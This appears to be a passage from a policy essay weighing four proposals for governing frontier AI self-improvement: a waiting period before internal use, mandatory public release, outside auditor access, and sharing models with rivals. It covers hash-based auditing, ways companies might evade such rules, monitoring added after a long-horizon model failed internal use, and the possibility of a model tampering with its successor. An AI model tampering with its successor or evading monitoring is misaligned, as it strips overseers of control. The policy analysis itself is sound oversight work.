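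The obvious objection is that companies need revenue, which they get by selling better models. In mid-2026 the essay gave perhaps a 10% chance that models of the Mythos class would be the last that almost anyone could buy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger ones since then, so commercial pressure has kept the gap between internal and public models from growing without limit. Anthropic's recent pause on general releases tends to widen that gap, though the company also slowed some of its internal work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and moved the pretraining of the next from November to January at the earliest.

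### A waiting period

Four proposed rules would change who can use a new model and when.

| Rule | When the developer may use the model to build a stronger one | Who else must get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | After perhaps 60 to 90 days | Nobody |
| Patel's amendment | After at least 90 days of public use | The public |
| Third-party access | Immediately | Selected researchers and auditors |
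| Sharing among rivals | Immediately | Researchers at other AI companies |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause but wants legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The waiting period might start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. This would give people time to test a newly trained model before it is used to develop its successor.

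The wait would slow research less than its length might suggest, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If a company trains a new model every three months, a 60-day wait keeps its researchers on the older model for two months out of three. If the loop sped up until a new model arrived every two weeks, they would always be working with one that was four or five generations old. A fixed wait is therefore a useful speed limit, because it slows research only a little at a moderate pace and much more during an explosion.

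Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently support each other. Still, the estimated delays are all shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in an earlier essay could greatly reduce the risk.

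The wait keeps a developer from using its best research tool for capability research for two or three months, while a competitor outside the law can use its own immediately. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment, though Amodei said the company might lengthen it, according to The Straits Times. Gould and Bostock estimate that this shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it applied throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. Even six more generations of Claude, which Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, would add only 84 days of waiting in total.

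The commitment also leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. It covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities" and forbids research "aimed at" making future models more capable, but Anthropic decides which models and projects fit those descriptions. A team could use an unreleased model for work with another aim, such as repairing training software or studying safety, and still make the next model more capable.

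A law would need something an inspector could check. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact numbers that make up a model, for each version of its model. The waiting period would start when the auditor received the hash, and until it ended the developer could use that version only for safety testing. Changing the model would change its hash, so the developer could not register an early version and quietly use a later one. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version sooner, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

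A company might also try to avoid the rule by making many improvements too small to count as significant. annawang would prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. But continuing to train a model would not count as using it, so a model that learned from its own attempts at research problems could keep improving throughout the wait. Preventing this would mean restricting training too, which annawang opposes partly because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

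### Release before the model builds its successor

Patel accepts the wait Amodei proposes but would make companies release the model first and keep it on sale for at least 90 days. This would prevent the leading company from running several rounds of self-improvement before anyone outside had used the first model. Patel also expects the release to help developers improve alignment, to alert governments and the public, and to reduce racing.

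Some evidence suggests that wider use would reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in new ways that none of the company's existing tests had caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions and then restored limited access. Supporters of keeping such a model in-house can reply that OpenAI found the problems without exposing the public to them. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from June 2026, grants that internal use can help a company assess alignment, but recommends trying the model first on something less dangerous than AI research.

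The amendment could delay a careful developer's frontier research by much more than 90 days. According to the essay, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. The public got no model of that class until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. If Fable 5's release had started the 90 days, Anthropic would have had to wait until 7 September to use Mythos for frontier research, more than six months after internal use began. Patel would welcome that slowdown. But the amendment also gives a company a strong reason to release a model before the safeguards are ready, since each day without a release delays its research by another day.

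Companies might also release a model in name only, by setting a very high price, allowing each customer only a few requests, or selling a much weaker version. Lawmakers would have to specify how similar the public model must be to the internal one. Patel would count the safeguarded Fable as the public release of Mythos. That seems reasonable, but every extra safeguard makes the public version a poorer test of the internal one.

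Existing laws give companies a reason to delay public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that California and New York require large developers to assess risks before publicly releasing a frontier model. According to the essay, such rules, like proposals to hold companies liable for harm, could delay release without affecting internal use. It recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Under Patel's rule, a company that delayed release would also have to delay using the model for research.

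### Access for outside researchers and auditors

Companies could also give only a limited group of outsiders access to the model. *Model access for third-parties* argues that safety researchers, auditors and others working to reduce AI risk should have access as good as the insiders'. They could then put billions of dollars' worth of AI labour into their own work, and the people checking a company would have tools as recent as the company's own. This would reduce the risk of a problem going undetected, but it would not slow the loop unless somebody acted on what the outsiders found.

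Access to the model may not be enough if it is too expensive to use much, or if its safeguards stop it from doing the work the researcher wants to study. In the discussion below the essay, one participant said that Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, did not have a version of Fable without the blocks on AI research. A METR employee wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring its ability to do AI research. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these restrictions for its tests before release, so companies can provide such versions if they choose.

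Giving outsiders access mainly puts security and trade secrets at risk, because every additional person with access could leak or steal something. The added risk need not be large. If there were one outsider with access for every five employees, and each person was equally likely to cause a leak, the risk would rise by a fifth. Outsiders who want to train the model or examine its internal workings would need deeper access and could reveal more of the company's methods.

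A company could satisfy a weak rule by picking friendly auditors, giving them little time or controlling what they publish. Even METR's long assessment of Anthropic was published with much of its evidence redacted. Evaluators may also keep quiet about what access they have. Some argued that they should, because companies would otherwise face demands for access from everyone else. Others thought this would give up public pressure and gain nothing in return. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee, which would mean their entry did not depend on a company's goodwill. A right to publish their findings would be just as important.

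### Sharing internal models with rivals

The most radical of the four rules would make a developer offer any model it uses internally to researchers at rival companies. Suppose a company spends a billion dollars on a model that doubles the speed of its AI research. If four competitors can use the same model the next day, they may speed up just as much, leaving the company with no advantage over them. Companies would therefore have less reason to automate AI research and more reason to spend their money on something they could keep to themselves, such as better data. The rule would also make it harder for one company to build an overwhelming lead.

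In the short term, though, the rule would probably speed up overall AI progress by making slower companies competitive again. Having more companies at the frontier would make it harder to agree on a slowdown. The rule would also require Anthropic to give less careful developers the help that the Fable 5 safeguard was meant to deny them. Developers would still have a commercial reason to build models that are good at research, because those models also write code that customers pay for.

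Evasion would be fairly easy. A company could offer rivals a slower or weaker version, charge a prohibitive price, or keep its best methods for using the model secret. An inspector would have to compare what the company's own researchers use with what it offers others. That is a smaller job than monitoring every data centre, but it requires technical staff that few governments have.

### Misuse and foreign rivals

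The strongest objection to broad access is that some misuse can't be undone. Public use can reveal a flaw in a safeguard, which is helpful if the result is a bad answer but much less so if it is an engineered virus. The case for access is therefore weakest in biology, where one failure could be catastrophic. Even *Beware delaying public deployment* says that holding back a model probably reduces misuse in the short term. The paper expresses uncertainty about the next one to five years, and suggests that delay is probably harmful in the long run because society sees each danger later and has less practice in defending against it.

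Mills describes a compromise that some people favour, in which companies keep their frontier models in-house and give outsiders access through products for areas such as science and mathematics. A customer who can only use a drug-design product has fewer opportunities to misuse the underlying model, but also can't test whether it would tamper with its successor. This approach would therefore share some of the benefits of AI while allowing little outside scrutiny of the self-improvement loop.

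The other reply concerns foreign rivals. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and an American waiting period would not bind a Chinese company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore an international agreement.

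The effect of a 60-to-90-day wait depends on the size of the lead. If the lead is about four months, which is how far open models lagged in an estimate cited by Chan and colleagues, a two-month delay would use up half of it. A wait that saved several years would need China's cooperation or much stronger limits on its access to chips. Public release would shorten the lead further if rivals could use the model in their own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but still argues that the benefits are larger.

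### Where the two sides agree

Patel accepts much of the restrictors' answer. He agrees that companies could take time to build safeguards before a release. He also thinks public models might sensibly refuse frontier AI research, so that adversaries could not use them in their own self-improvement loops while American companies wait. Anthropic did something close to this with Fable 5, as long as users know about the refusal and Anthropic also has to wait.

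The concession weakens the amendment as a safety test. Millions of people might use the model for 90 days, but none of them could try it on the work it was about to do inside the company. Auditors with unrestricted access could, so Patel's amendment would work better alongside third-party access than alone. Amodei already supports both a wait and embedded evaluators, and wants the government to be able to block dangerous internal uses as well as public releases.

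The remaining disagreement is about a model that its developer can't make safe enough to release in any form. Patel's rule would bar the company from using it to build a successor, while Amodei's would allow this after the wait if the government did not object.
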